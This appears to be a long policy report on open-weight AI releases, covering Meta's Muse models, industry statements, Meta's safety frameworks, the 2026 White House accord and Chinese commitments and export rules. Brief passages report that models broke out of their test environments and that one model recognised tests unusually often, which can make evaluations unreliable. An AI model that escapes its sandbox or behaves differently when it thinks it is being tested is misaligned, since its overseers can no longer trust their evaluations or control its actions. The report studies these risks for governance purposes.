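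In August 2026 Meta moved back towards open release. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company also said it would openly release a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time. She suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have a political argument for government support.

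Meta kept this promise on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open, which is the promised model according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Lambert thinks the extra safety training lowered its score by about one point on a widely used index of model performance. By then it was no longer Meta's best model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without saying whether it would open the weights. Meta had also launched the stronger, closed Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open. In his August essay, Zuckerberg had called even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable", and the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 came out a little over two months after that essay. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company that wanted both the lead and the credit for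 openness would behave this way.

Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reports Wang's explanation that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) gives some support for the security reason. It reports that Meta could not rule out that the larger version, Muse Wonder Full, would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats without mitigations. With mitigations, Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower". Some of those mitigations are classifiers that run alongside the model, and anyone who downloaded the model could run it without them. However, Meta has not given this as its reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed, and it would probably have had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

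Kitson also sees a regulatory motive, because the EU AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. That motive can explain little about the release of Muse Spark Open, since its licence restricts how people may use it and, as Constantin notes, the exemption does not cover frontier models. It fits the release of Muse Glimmer much better, because that model is smaller and has an Apache 2.0 licence.

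Even some supporters of open models distrust Meta's motives. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). But he thought that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones.

#### Alibaba and Mistral

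Alibaba has mixed open and closed models for longer than Meta has. It published many Qwen models but kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed, offering them through its cloud. This suits a cloud company because the free models attract developers, who can then pay for the closed ones. Nothing suggests that Alibaba held back the Max models because they were dangerous.

Mistral has moved between open and closed releases. When it published Mistral 7B in 2023, it said it would also develop commercial models, so its closed releases broke no promise. It launched Mistral Large as a closed model in February 2024, on the same day as a partnership with Microsoft, which offered the model on its cloud. It released the weights of the next version, but only researchers could use them freely. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which has no such limit.

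Mistral Large 4, whose weights were still unpublished in mid-October, is harder to classify. Kitson wrote on 21 October that Mistral had "released" the trillion-parameter model to challenge Chinese dominance in open weights, but that does not necessarily mean anyone could download it. Lambert reads the announcement as part of a race in which Mistral and Reflection publicised their test scores and Meta released its weights first. Such publicity puts pressure on a company to release the weights, but it can still change its mind until it does.

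#### Licences that share revenue

Revenue limits like the one in Muse Spark Open's licence let a developer negotiate a share of what inference providers earn from its model. Lambert thinks complex licences are an unnecessary risk for developers who want wide adoption, and notes that Meta's licence leaves it unclear whether companies can safely train other models on Muse Spark Open's outputs.

Revenue sharing weakens one of the main reasons to close a model, because a developer that earns money whenever a large provider runs its weights loses less by publishing them. It also gives the developer contracts with some of the model's biggest operators, although the developer must be able to enforce the licence to collect the money.

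### The July 2026 statement

The industry's fullest joint defence of open release is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a statement dated 24 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models, prompted the statement. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The same weekend, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, the US government accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of stealing intellectual property.

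Thirty-two companies and organisations signed the statement on the first day (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and Microsoft put the number above 270 a day later. Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Amazon, Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI all signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot did not, which is unsurprising because the statement was about American leadership.

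Google and OpenAI also signed, although both keep their best models closed, so a signature reveals little about what a company will publish. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model on which all three companies depend. The signatories ask policymakers to fund computing power and shared data and to avoid "premature restrictions", but the statement doesn't commit them to anything. Many of them would also profit from more open models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven companies that offered the model through their APIs on release day, and six of them had signed.

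The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They say customers can choose a cheaper model suited to each task, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that the resulting competition lowers prices for models, chips, cloud services and applications. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and want the law to deal separately with unlawful copying of closed models.

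On safety, they argue that closed models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that open models let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards, and give defenders tools comparable to attackers' tools. As an example, Zuckerberg wrote in his August essay that Hugging Face had used widely available open models to fix vulnerabilities during a recent security incident.

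The statement also concedes that weights, once released, "are beyond the original developer's control". The signatories add that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Meta and Mistral thus publicly accept the main reason promises about conduct after release mean less for them. They argue that governments should not prohibit open weights and should tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". This leaves open what a developer should do before it publishes a dangerous model.

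### The case against releasing the most capable models

The strongest reply came three days later from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and accepts much of what the signatories wrote about access, competition and customers' control. He does not want a ban, and argues that stopping American businesses from using these models would not improve safety because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse them.

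His objection concerns models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. Once the weights of such a model are public, nobody can withdraw them, and it is very difficult to apply guardrails or monitor use. He also rejects the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks these tests should determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

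Anthropic sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones could benefit it, and critics accused it of seeking that benefit. But readers can judge the argument separately from the company's interests, and the tests would apply to Anthropic too.

The dispute is largely about when evidence of harm is needed. Zuckerberg's position on biology in his essay is similar to the signatories'. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, and he would rather control physical materials than knowledge. If "harmful examples emerge", he writes, Meta should adjust its strategy. That policy is workable for a closed model, but with open weights, thousands of people may have copies before the first harmful case, and adjusting the strategy would affect only later models.

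Withholding models has drawbacks too. Defenders may go without useful tools, and a few companies gain power over everyone else. The signatories' case seems stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. A defender can use the same model to find a software flaw and fix it, sometimes within hours, but finding a biological vulnerability does not produce a vaccine. A single rule for all capabilities would probably be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

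### What each motive means for an agreement

If a company publishes weights to make money, we would expect it to stop when it takes the lead or when closed access earns more. The record fits the second prediction better. Meta was behind when it closed Muse Spark, but it now had a model it wanted to build its own products on and, soon afterwards, to sell. Muse Wonder, which Lambert ranks behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, is also closed. Alibaba's Max models and several of Mistral's fit the same pattern.

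Commercial motives can also push a company back towards openness. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models are usually released first. In the summer of 2026 no American company had a strong open model, so Meta could expect many users for one that was no longer its best. Under these conditions, Meta gives up little by promising to withhold its most capable model, which makes the promise easy to obtain. The promise might not last if a competitor released an equally good model, because Meta would then have nothing to protect. An agreement would work better if the duty to withhold depended on a model's capabilities rather than on whether it is the company's best, because older models can also be dangerous.

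A company that releases weights on principle should stop when it sees evidence of danger, but it is hard to agree on what counts as evidence. Zuckerberg's test has changed. In 2024 it was a large change in capability, in 2025 it was a general promise to be careful, and by 2026, for biology, it was the appearance of harmful examples. Such examples could easily appear too late to stop a release, whereas the 2024 test could work in time. Muse Wonder would have been a good test of Meta's principle if the company had explained its decision, but Wang mentioned security and performance together, so outsiders cannot tell whether the biological risk alone would have been enough. Under an agreement, companies like Meta could be asked to write down, before testing a model, which results would lead them to keep its weights private.

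DeepSeek comes closest to acting as a company would if it released weights on principle. It has kept publishing strong models under permissive terms since Liang's 2024 interview, even after R1 made it famous in January 2025, when it could easily have started charging for exclusive access. But his argument about recruitment would also explain this behaviour, and DeepSeek has faced less pressure to earn money than most of its competitors because Liang's hedge fund financed it. Under a new policy, DeepSeek approves downloads separately from its hosted service, which at least gives it a point at which it could stop a release in response to evidence.

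State strategy explains the timing less well. DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing weights well before the State Council endorsed open-source AI in 2025, so Beijing seems to have adopted a practice that companies had chosen for their own reasons. Alibaba has also kept flagships closed without any visible objection from the government. In the United States, the July signatories were lobbying the government when they used the language of national leadership to argue against restrictions officials were considering. This doesn't mean that companies would defy a direct order. Beijing could use export rules to stop a release, and Washington has already shown with Anthropic's Fable 5 that it can suspend a model. A change of policy in either capital could therefore undermine a pledge that only companies sign. Amodei thinks safety testing would have to be global to work and would need the Chinese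 government's agreement. He considers that agreement possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too.

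## How does Meta combine open releases with the safety pledges it has signed?

Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, three days before it signed its first safety pledge, the White House commitments. It has since joined the Frontier Model Forum and signed the Seoul commitments and the White House pact of September 2026, and it still publishes weights. None of these agreements forbids open release. They let Meta decide which dangers would rule it out, so Meta's own rules matter most.

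### What Meta has joined

| Date | Agreement | What Meta took on | Bearing on open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Testing, reporting, and security for unreleased weights | Promises about particular models covered only those beyond the frontier of the time, which Llama 2 was not |
| May 2024 | Frontier Model Forum | Joint safety research and information-sharing | No direct limit |
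| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | A published safety framework, and a promise to withhold models that exceed its thresholds | Depends on where Meta sets the thresholds |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No known provision |

The Seoul commitments came closest to limiting open release, and Meta did more to keep them than Mistral or Zhipu did. Meta published a safety framework in February 2025, shortly before the deadline, which was the summit in France.

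All four agreements are voluntary, and Meta would face no set penalty for breaking them. It refused to sign the EU code of practice, the only agreement backed by a statute.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The newest agreement is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. Six executives signed it on 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. He reports four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

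1. They should run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
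3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee this work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. Duball quotes Zuckerberg telling reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do".

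The September text had no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
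| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The last item is only an aim. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline by signing a contract, forming a team and publishing a plan.

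None of the four commitments, as Mascellino and Duball report them, mentions open weights. The signatories can hardly have overlooked the subject, since five of the six companies, all but Anthropic, have published the weights of at least one language model. They probably preferred to leave it out because the text is only about a page long and so many of them release weights.

Most of the text applies easily to an open-weight developer, since a board committee can review a decision to publish weights like any other. The first commitment is harder to apply because Meta can monitor a model "during deployment" on its own service, but it cannot monitor copies that other people run or ensure that those copies never break into anything. If the duty covered downloaded copies, Meta could not have kept it after publishing Muse Spark Open two weeks later.

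The hacking clause seems more likely to cover only the signatories' own tests and services. Mascellino notes that it followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments. On this narrower reading, Meta can comply, and the accord does not cover what happens to a model after someone downloads it.

Meta had also started work on the fourth commitment before it signed. When it returned to open release in August, it announced a new independent board governance structure for model releases, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). The independence of any Meta board committee is debatable, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the directors.

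### How Meta's safety framework works

Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would rate the risk of each frontier model as moderate, high or critical. It would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and it would stop developing a critical-risk model until it could make the model less dangerous.

In April 2026, Meta replaced this document with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it introduced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new framework keeps the three levels and adds loss of control as a third area of risk.

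For each area, Meta describes outcomes it wants to prevent and the scenarios that could lead to them. In one cyber scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of experts would need a month or more to find. In chemistry and biology, the scenarios range from small, low-skilled groups carrying out complex laboratory work to well-resourced experts developing a new biological agent faster. Under loss of control, Meta considers that developers could become unable to evaluate a model before deployment or unable to monitor it in operation.

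| Level | What it means in the 2026 version | Response in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could itself contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting | Stop development | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, and deploy only if mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
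| High | Deployment could contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario | Do not release until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate | Deploy only if mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant capabilities but could not contribute substantially to such a scenario | Release | Deploy |

The 2026 version is less strict about critical models, since Meta no longer starts from a commitment to stop. For high-risk models, the change is mostly in tone, because the 2025 version also allowed release after mitigation.

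Meta first records how it plans to deploy a model, with open release as one option, and chooses comparable models to measure it against. Testers then usually examine a version without safety mitigations. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk use the test results to assign the model one of the three levels. Staff add mitigations, check that they work and estimate the remaining risk. One of the two officials then approves the model, asks for more tests or demands further mitigations.

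Meta has pledged to publish a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed, with its results, methods and reasons for deploying. It has also pledged to update a report when circumstances materially change its risk assessment, and gives the move from closed deployment to open release as an example. This rule is sensible because a report that relies on filters on Meta's servers does not describe the risk of a model that anyone can run without them.

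Meta applies the same three risk levels to open and closed models, but says that mitigations must reduce a model's risk to a level "commensurate for its deployment mechanism". This requirement adds little for a model rated moderate before any mitigation, because Meta already regards such a model as safe for broad deployment. It matters a great deal for a model that starts at high, because the available mitigations depend on how Meta releases it. Filters and account bans can reduce the risk of a closed model. If Meta publishes the weights, the only mitigations sure to reach every user are those inside the model, such as training it to refuse, which fine-tuning can undo, or leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

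If Meta takes the 2026 framework seriously, it should rule out open release for almost any model that rates high before mitigation, unless it can show that the mitigations survive an attempt to remove them. The three levels do not include that rule, so Meta's officials have to reach the conclusion case by case.

Meta's framework measures its cyber scenarios against what attackers could do without frontier AI. This is useful because it appears to rule out a common excuse, that a model is safe merely because a competitor has already published one that is equally good at hacking. The definition of a critical model is weaker against this excuse, because a model cannot "uniquely enable" an attack that another model already makes possible.

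By October 2026, Meta was using a successor, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It seems to have kept at least some of the levels, since Meta rated the closed Muse Wonder in the same terms that month.

### The evaluation of Muse Spark Open

Patience reports that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model and committed five days later to publishing its weights. The weights came out in October as Muse Spark Open, so Meta had more than two months to watch how people used the model on its own service, an advantage similar to that of staged access. But Meta had already promised the release. If the open version was evaluated after that promise, a bad result would have forced Meta to back out publicly.

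Meta gave the model additional safety training because, according to its release announcement, open weights "carry their own considerations". Downloaded copies lack the filters on Meta's own service, so safety depends more on the model's refusals.

The extra training should help prevent casual misuse and keep ordinary users from getting harmful answers by accident. It offers much less protection against someone prepared to retrain the model. PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open on the day of release, so modification by outsiders was planned. The model is also fairly easy to run for its size. Meta advertises that it works on two high-end Apple desktop computers, and the software company Unsloth offers a version converted for local use, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. Retraining the model takes far more hardware, but people can download a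 copy that someone else has modified.

In the announcement, Meta says it evaluated the model under its current framework, "covering the most severe risks", and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It also says the results show strong safeguards in the categories it measured. Meta gives no safety scores or risk level in the announcement, but refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "available soon".

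No full report seems to have appeared by early December, although Meta may have published one without attracting notice. The report was not ready on the day of release. Under the April framework, Meta had promised such reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Even a short delay matters for an open release, because once the weights are public, outside criticism can no longer change the decision to release them.

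Meta's reports on its closed models give a fuller account. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on the original model in the series, found that the model had low rates of deception and was less willing than comparable models to assist with cyber misuse. It also includes unfavourable results, such as the model's vulnerability to adaptive jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that the model recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before.

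That last result matters for open release. Meta's April framework lists the ability to recognise a test among the capabilities that could make evaluations unreliable. If a closed model may be behaving better in tests than in use, its developer can compare the test results with the model's behaviour on its service, but a developer can't make that comparison for downloaded copies. Muse Spark 1.2 may not recognise tests to the same degree, but whether it does is one of the results outsiders would most want to see for an open release.

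A more serious concern is that Muse Spark 1.2 may pose a high risk without mitigations. Meta offered the previous version, 1.1, through its own assistant and an API. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, Meta could not rule out a high risk in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity before mitigations, but rated the risk moderate or lower after them. Muse Spark 1.2 came out only about a month later and was more advanced, so it was probably not clearly safer before mitigations.

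One innocent explanation is that better tests settled the matter in the model's favour, since "could not rule out" is a cautious standard. Another is that Meta made the dangerous knowledge itself harder to recover, for instance by changing the training data. But if the open model's rating depends on refusals, it describes the model as Meta shipped it, not the model an attacker would use after removing them. The announcement's statement that the model met the thresholds is compatible with all three possibilities.

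By contrast, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card for the small model it released openly in August, reports assessments in all three risk areas and gives a rating of moderate or lower for chemistry and biology. Such a rating is more believable for a 30-billion-parameter model, which is an easier case.

### What would have counted as failing

Under the April framework, a model fails if Meta concludes that releasing it as planned could "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophic scenarios even after mitigations. An open model might fail, for example, if people with modest training used a fine-tuned copy to plan a complex biological procedure in a trial and did much better than people without it. It would also fail if a modified copy reliably found and exploited serious flaws in widely used software.

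Nobody outside Meta can say how much better those people would have to do, or how many flaws the model would have to find. Meta says it does "not have a fixed set of evaluations" for every frontier model, because capabilities and test methods keep changing. This is reasonable for a young science, and a fixed list would soon become too easy, but it means Meta chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether a contribution is substantial. Two companies could apply the same wording to the same results and reach different decisions.

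If Muse Spark 1.2 had failed, Meta could have added mitigations, tested it again and might still have released the weights. It could also have left the model on its own service, where filters would have counted towards the rating. There is still no public example of Meta's thresholds stopping an open release. Muse Wonder comes closest, but Meta has not said that its framework required the model to stay closed.

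### Nvidia and OpenAI

Nvidia and OpenAI also signed the Joint Commitment and release weights, but their situations differ from Meta's. Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, earns most of its money from chips, so it benefits when other companies run open models, no matter who developed them. OpenAI mostly sells access to closed models, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two smaller models, called gpt-oss.

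OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss is a clearer example of a test for open release. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. It reported that even this version stayed below the "high" level in its own safety framework. OpenAI also set its own threshold and ran its own test, but it stated what it had tried and what result would have worried it. The test was easier to pass because gpt-oss was well behind the frontier. It would be more informative for Muse Spark Open, which is a much stronger model.

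### Can the pledges bind Meta?

Meta's record supports the view that safety pledges can include open-weight developers. Meta promised a safety framework in Seoul, then wrote one that treats open release as a distinct kind of deployment and requires testing before it. It kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for more than two months and gave it further safety training before releasing the weights. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a higher grade for safety frameworks than Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Those companies could adopt similar procedures without giving up open release.

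The less charitable reading is that Meta could join because the wording left it free to continue its open releases. Meta sets its own thresholds, and the 2026 framework uses terms such as "substantially" and "acceptable levels", which allow a wide range of decisions. The Joint Commitment adds auditors but sets no risk standard for them to apply. When Meta moved its best available open model from a closed service to public download, it announced that the model had passed and published the full evaluation later.

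Both readings are partly right, but they concern different parts of Meta's conduct. The pledges appear to have affected how Meta prepares a release, although it might have done some of that work anyway to protect its reputation. There is little sign so far that the pledges affect whether Meta goes ahead with a release. Muse Spark Open would be better evidence if Meta had published the model's pre-mitigation rating, the results for a deliberately modified copy and the level at which it would have withheld the weights.

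Meta has agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December. With access to the unmitigated model, the auditor could check whether the October decision followed Meta's framework and whether the safety training withstands fine-tuning. The reported terms of the Joint Commitment do not require Meta to give the auditor that access, or to wait for the findings before it publishes its next set of weights.

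## What have DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu promised, and to whom?

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, so it has made the same promises as Meta to the same audience. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign them. They made their main safety promises to a Chinese industry alliance, in a text that resembles the Seoul commitments but seems to lack the promise to withhold a dangerous model. All three companies also answer to the Chinese government, which could stop them from publishing weights. In October 2026 it proposed export rules that would require developers to get a licence before publishing their most capable models, although it plans to grant the licence automatically.

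### Who signed which agreement

| Agreement | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| China's AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | Appears to have signed | Signed | Signed |
| White House pact (September 2026) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

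When the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, it called the spread of signatories across the United States, China and the Middle East a world first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign and that most others were "conspicuously absent".

MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in February 2025 that Nvidia and the American start-up Magic had joined the list after the summit. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, also joined, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

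DeepSeek's absence in May 2024 may mean little, because few people outside China had heard of the company and the organisers may not have asked it to join. This doesn't explain Alibaba's absence well, since Alibaba was already one of China's largest AI developers. Neither company joined when it had a later chance.

Signing the Seoul commitments has made little visible difference so far. By the summer of 2026, Zhipu still had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and its score in the Future of Life Institute's index was almost the same as Alibaba's, which had promised nothing in Seoul. The best evidence of restraint at Zhipu is the staged release of GLM-5.3, but because the company has published no thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether the commitments influenced that decision.

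### The promises made in China

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent are among the signatories of China's AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance launched the commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the alliance as part of CAICT, a research academy under the country's industry ministry, so the companies made their promises to a body closer to the state than its name suggests.

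AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises six commitments. Signatories are to test their models rigorously, protect data, secure their infrastructure, become more transparent, carry out safety research and set up teams to manage safety risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that much of their language matches that of the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to look for severe threats through red-teaming, be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and build internal structures for safety.

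The Seoul signatories agreed to set danger thresholds and to withhold a model that exceeds them. The Chinese commitments seem to contain neither promise, so a developer could test a model, find that it gives serious help to attackers, report this honestly and publish the weights anyway without breaking them. AGORA's summary also mentions no separate duty for developers that publish weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do.

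A second Chinese text, "AI Security and Safety Commitments", came from members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and ITHome published it in Chinese and English. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this network, which dates from February 2025, as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. A translator probably put both "security" and "safety" in the title because Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan*, for both. A Chinese promise about *anquan* can therefore concern a model that escapes human control, a data leak or a threat to the state.

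The association's members call their text self-regulation and promise to accept supervision from all sectors of society, but they name no body that would check compliance or penalise a company for failing to comply. DeepSeek and Alibaba promised testing and transparency eighteen months before the Future of Life Institute gave both companies failing grades for risk assessment. If they tested more than they disclosed, they did little to keep their promise of transparency. DeepSeek has improved since, first by paying for Concordia AI's independent assessment and then by adopting its December release policy. It took both steps about two years after signing, so other pressures may explain them better than the commitments do.

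### The Shanghai–Concordia framework

The Chinese commitments contain little about how to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The most detailed Chinese guidance on this is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026.

The framework describes a cycle. A developer identifies the risks a model could pose, sets thresholds for them, analyses the model, compares the results with the thresholds, and adds mitigations where necessary. Governance arrangements, such as clear responsibility and outside review, run alongside. Below each red line the authors add a yellow line as an early warning, which creates three zones:

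- In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment.
- In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

Evaluators place a model in a zone based on its capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and the people who might cause harm. In principle, this suits the framework to open-weight models, because publishing the weights changes the last two factors even if capabilities stay the same. A model could therefore be green as a hosted service and yellow as a download. However, the main response to a yellow rating is controlled deployment, which is possible only before the weights are released.

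Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version to a range of leading models in 2025 and found none that crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A developer that took these results literally would have had to justify publishing almost any strong model without further safeguards, but Chinese developers continued to publish such models.

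The framework's main users appear to be its authors. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers many of the same risks, and Zhipu helped to write the supplement for open-weight models. But Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not publicly committed to apply the framework to their own releases. They could adopt its method immediately, and an agreement could reasonably include a commitment to do so, since the framework's authors are Chinese and it doesn't depend on any Western government's judgement.

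### The talks of July 2026

While companies were making these voluntary commitments, the Chinese government was considering direct control. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 8 July 2026, cited three people familiar with the discussions. It reported that over the previous month the commerce ministry had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Two of the sources said the participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models. The restrictions might apply only to future releases, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

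Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under China's national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. They feared Washington could use Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit flaws in Chinese software. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) notes that the Financial Times reported similar consultations on 21 July, which also involved chip companies. Two separate accounts make it likely that the talks took place, although all the details come from anonymous sources.

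Reuters also reports that Chinese legal experts met in May to discuss rules for open-source AI, and that an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The experts suggested a three-tier system that resembles a safety regime more closely than anything the officials reportedly discussed. Developers of basic tools would only file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could release them only within China.

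In August, Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. President Xi Jinping had called in July for China to encourage open source, which some observers took as a full endorsement of open weights. Webster pointed out that in the same speech Xi also called for security and controllability, and ended by warning about loss of control.

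Webster has no doubt that Beijing could prevent Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or other means. He concludes that officials did not regard the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. That seems right, although governments sometimes tolerate a risk because they have not yet agreed on a response.

He also considers what might change their minds. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models, because the state already controls the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger, but British and American government testers had found in July that recent Chinese models were still significantly behind in offensive cyber capabilities. If this is correct, the pressure for control will grow as Chinese models improve, whatever the companies have promised.

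### The draft export rules of October 2026

The talks led China's commerce and science ministries to propose on 16 October adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) opened the draft to public comment until 15 November. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ministries would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict the other 26, which companies would need a licence to export.

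The limits for large models are in an annex to the announcement. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, a model's core technology becomes restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations of computing to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

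The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion fragments of training text would therefore need 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the 10^26 limit. Many large Chinese models use only a small part of their weights for any one fragment, so they can have more than 2 trillion total parameters and still be well below the limit.

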